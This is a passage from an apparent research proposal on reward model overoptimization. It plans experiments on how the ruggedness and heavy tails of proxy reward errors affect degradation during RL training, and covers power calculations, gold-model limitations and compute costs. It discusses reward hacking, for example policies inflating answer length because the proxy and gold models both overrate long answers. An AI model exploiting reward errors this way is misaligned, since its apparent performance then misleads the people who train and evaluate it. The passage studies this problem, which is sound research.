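|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tail matters | Little or none | Little or none | Large | Large |
| Policies mainly exploit sharp errors | Small | Large | Small | Large |
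| Ruggedness keeps training from finding large errors | Little or none | Little or none | Large | Small |

The second hypothesis extends Ackermann and colleagues' argument. Smooth, heavy-tailed errors would create the flat but wrong maxima that their theory leaves out, so this condition would test a case that their experiments did not. Repeating the runs with gradient regularisation would test the hypothesis further, because regularisation should help more when the error is rugged.

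More than one hypothesis could be partly right. Training can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the proxy, so some runs should use the gold reward with no added error. A fall in reward during those runs would show how much damage the training method does alone.

Each new random function Z gives a new proxy, and each proxy is one observation. An 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of ruggedness equal to one standard deviation of the outcome requires about 16 smooth and 16 rugged proxies, or eight per combination of ruggedness and tail. Distinguishing the first hypothesis from the third requires testing whether the effect of ruggedness differs between the two tails. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between those effects takes about 32 proxies per combination, or 128 in total. Using the same functions Z with both tails could reduce this number by removing some of the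 variation between proxies.

The artificial errors may not resemble those of real reward models, so the researchers should first measure autocorrelation and tails in trained reward models and choose values for the experiment within the range they find. The factorial experiment could show that ruggedness matters even if ordinary reward models differ too little in ruggedness for it to be a useful predictor.

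### Gold rewards and cost

Gold reward models are convenient because they can score millions of responses, but they are only substitutes for human judgement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and the size difference imitates that gap. A larger model can still share the proxies' errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture. If the gold model and a proxy both overrated long answers, a policy that wrote ever longer answers would seem to improve on both rewards.

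The gold model can also be wrong about unusual responses, so a fall in gold reward at high KL divergence may partly reflect its own errors. Researchers could use two gold models from different families and ask people to rate a sample of responses from the start, the peak and the end of each run. They could also include mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, as Ackermann and colleagues did when they trained policies with an AI judge. Correctness on these problems can be measured without another reward model.

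The compute needed depends mainly on the number of policies. Wolf and colleagues used small models, with proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters and a policy of 410 million. Each PPO run lasted 6,000 steps, and most methods took 32 runs (eight seeds, each with four rounds of training). Even at this scale, they ran one configuration with only four seeds because they lacked the compute for more.

Testing 90 reward models with every combination of three starting policies and two policy gradient methods would take 540 runs, about 17 times as many as Wolf and colleagues used for one of their methods. With 2,000 prompts evaluated at 20 checkpoints per run, as in their study, the gold model would score about 22 million responses. A smaller design would randomly assign each reward model to one policy and one method. This would take 90 runs and still include enough reward models to detect a correlation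 of 0.3, provided they come from many families and the outcome does not vary much between seeds. The researchers could then test the forecast on a few much larger reward models and policies, since a relationship among models with 70 million parameters might not hold at the sizes developers use.
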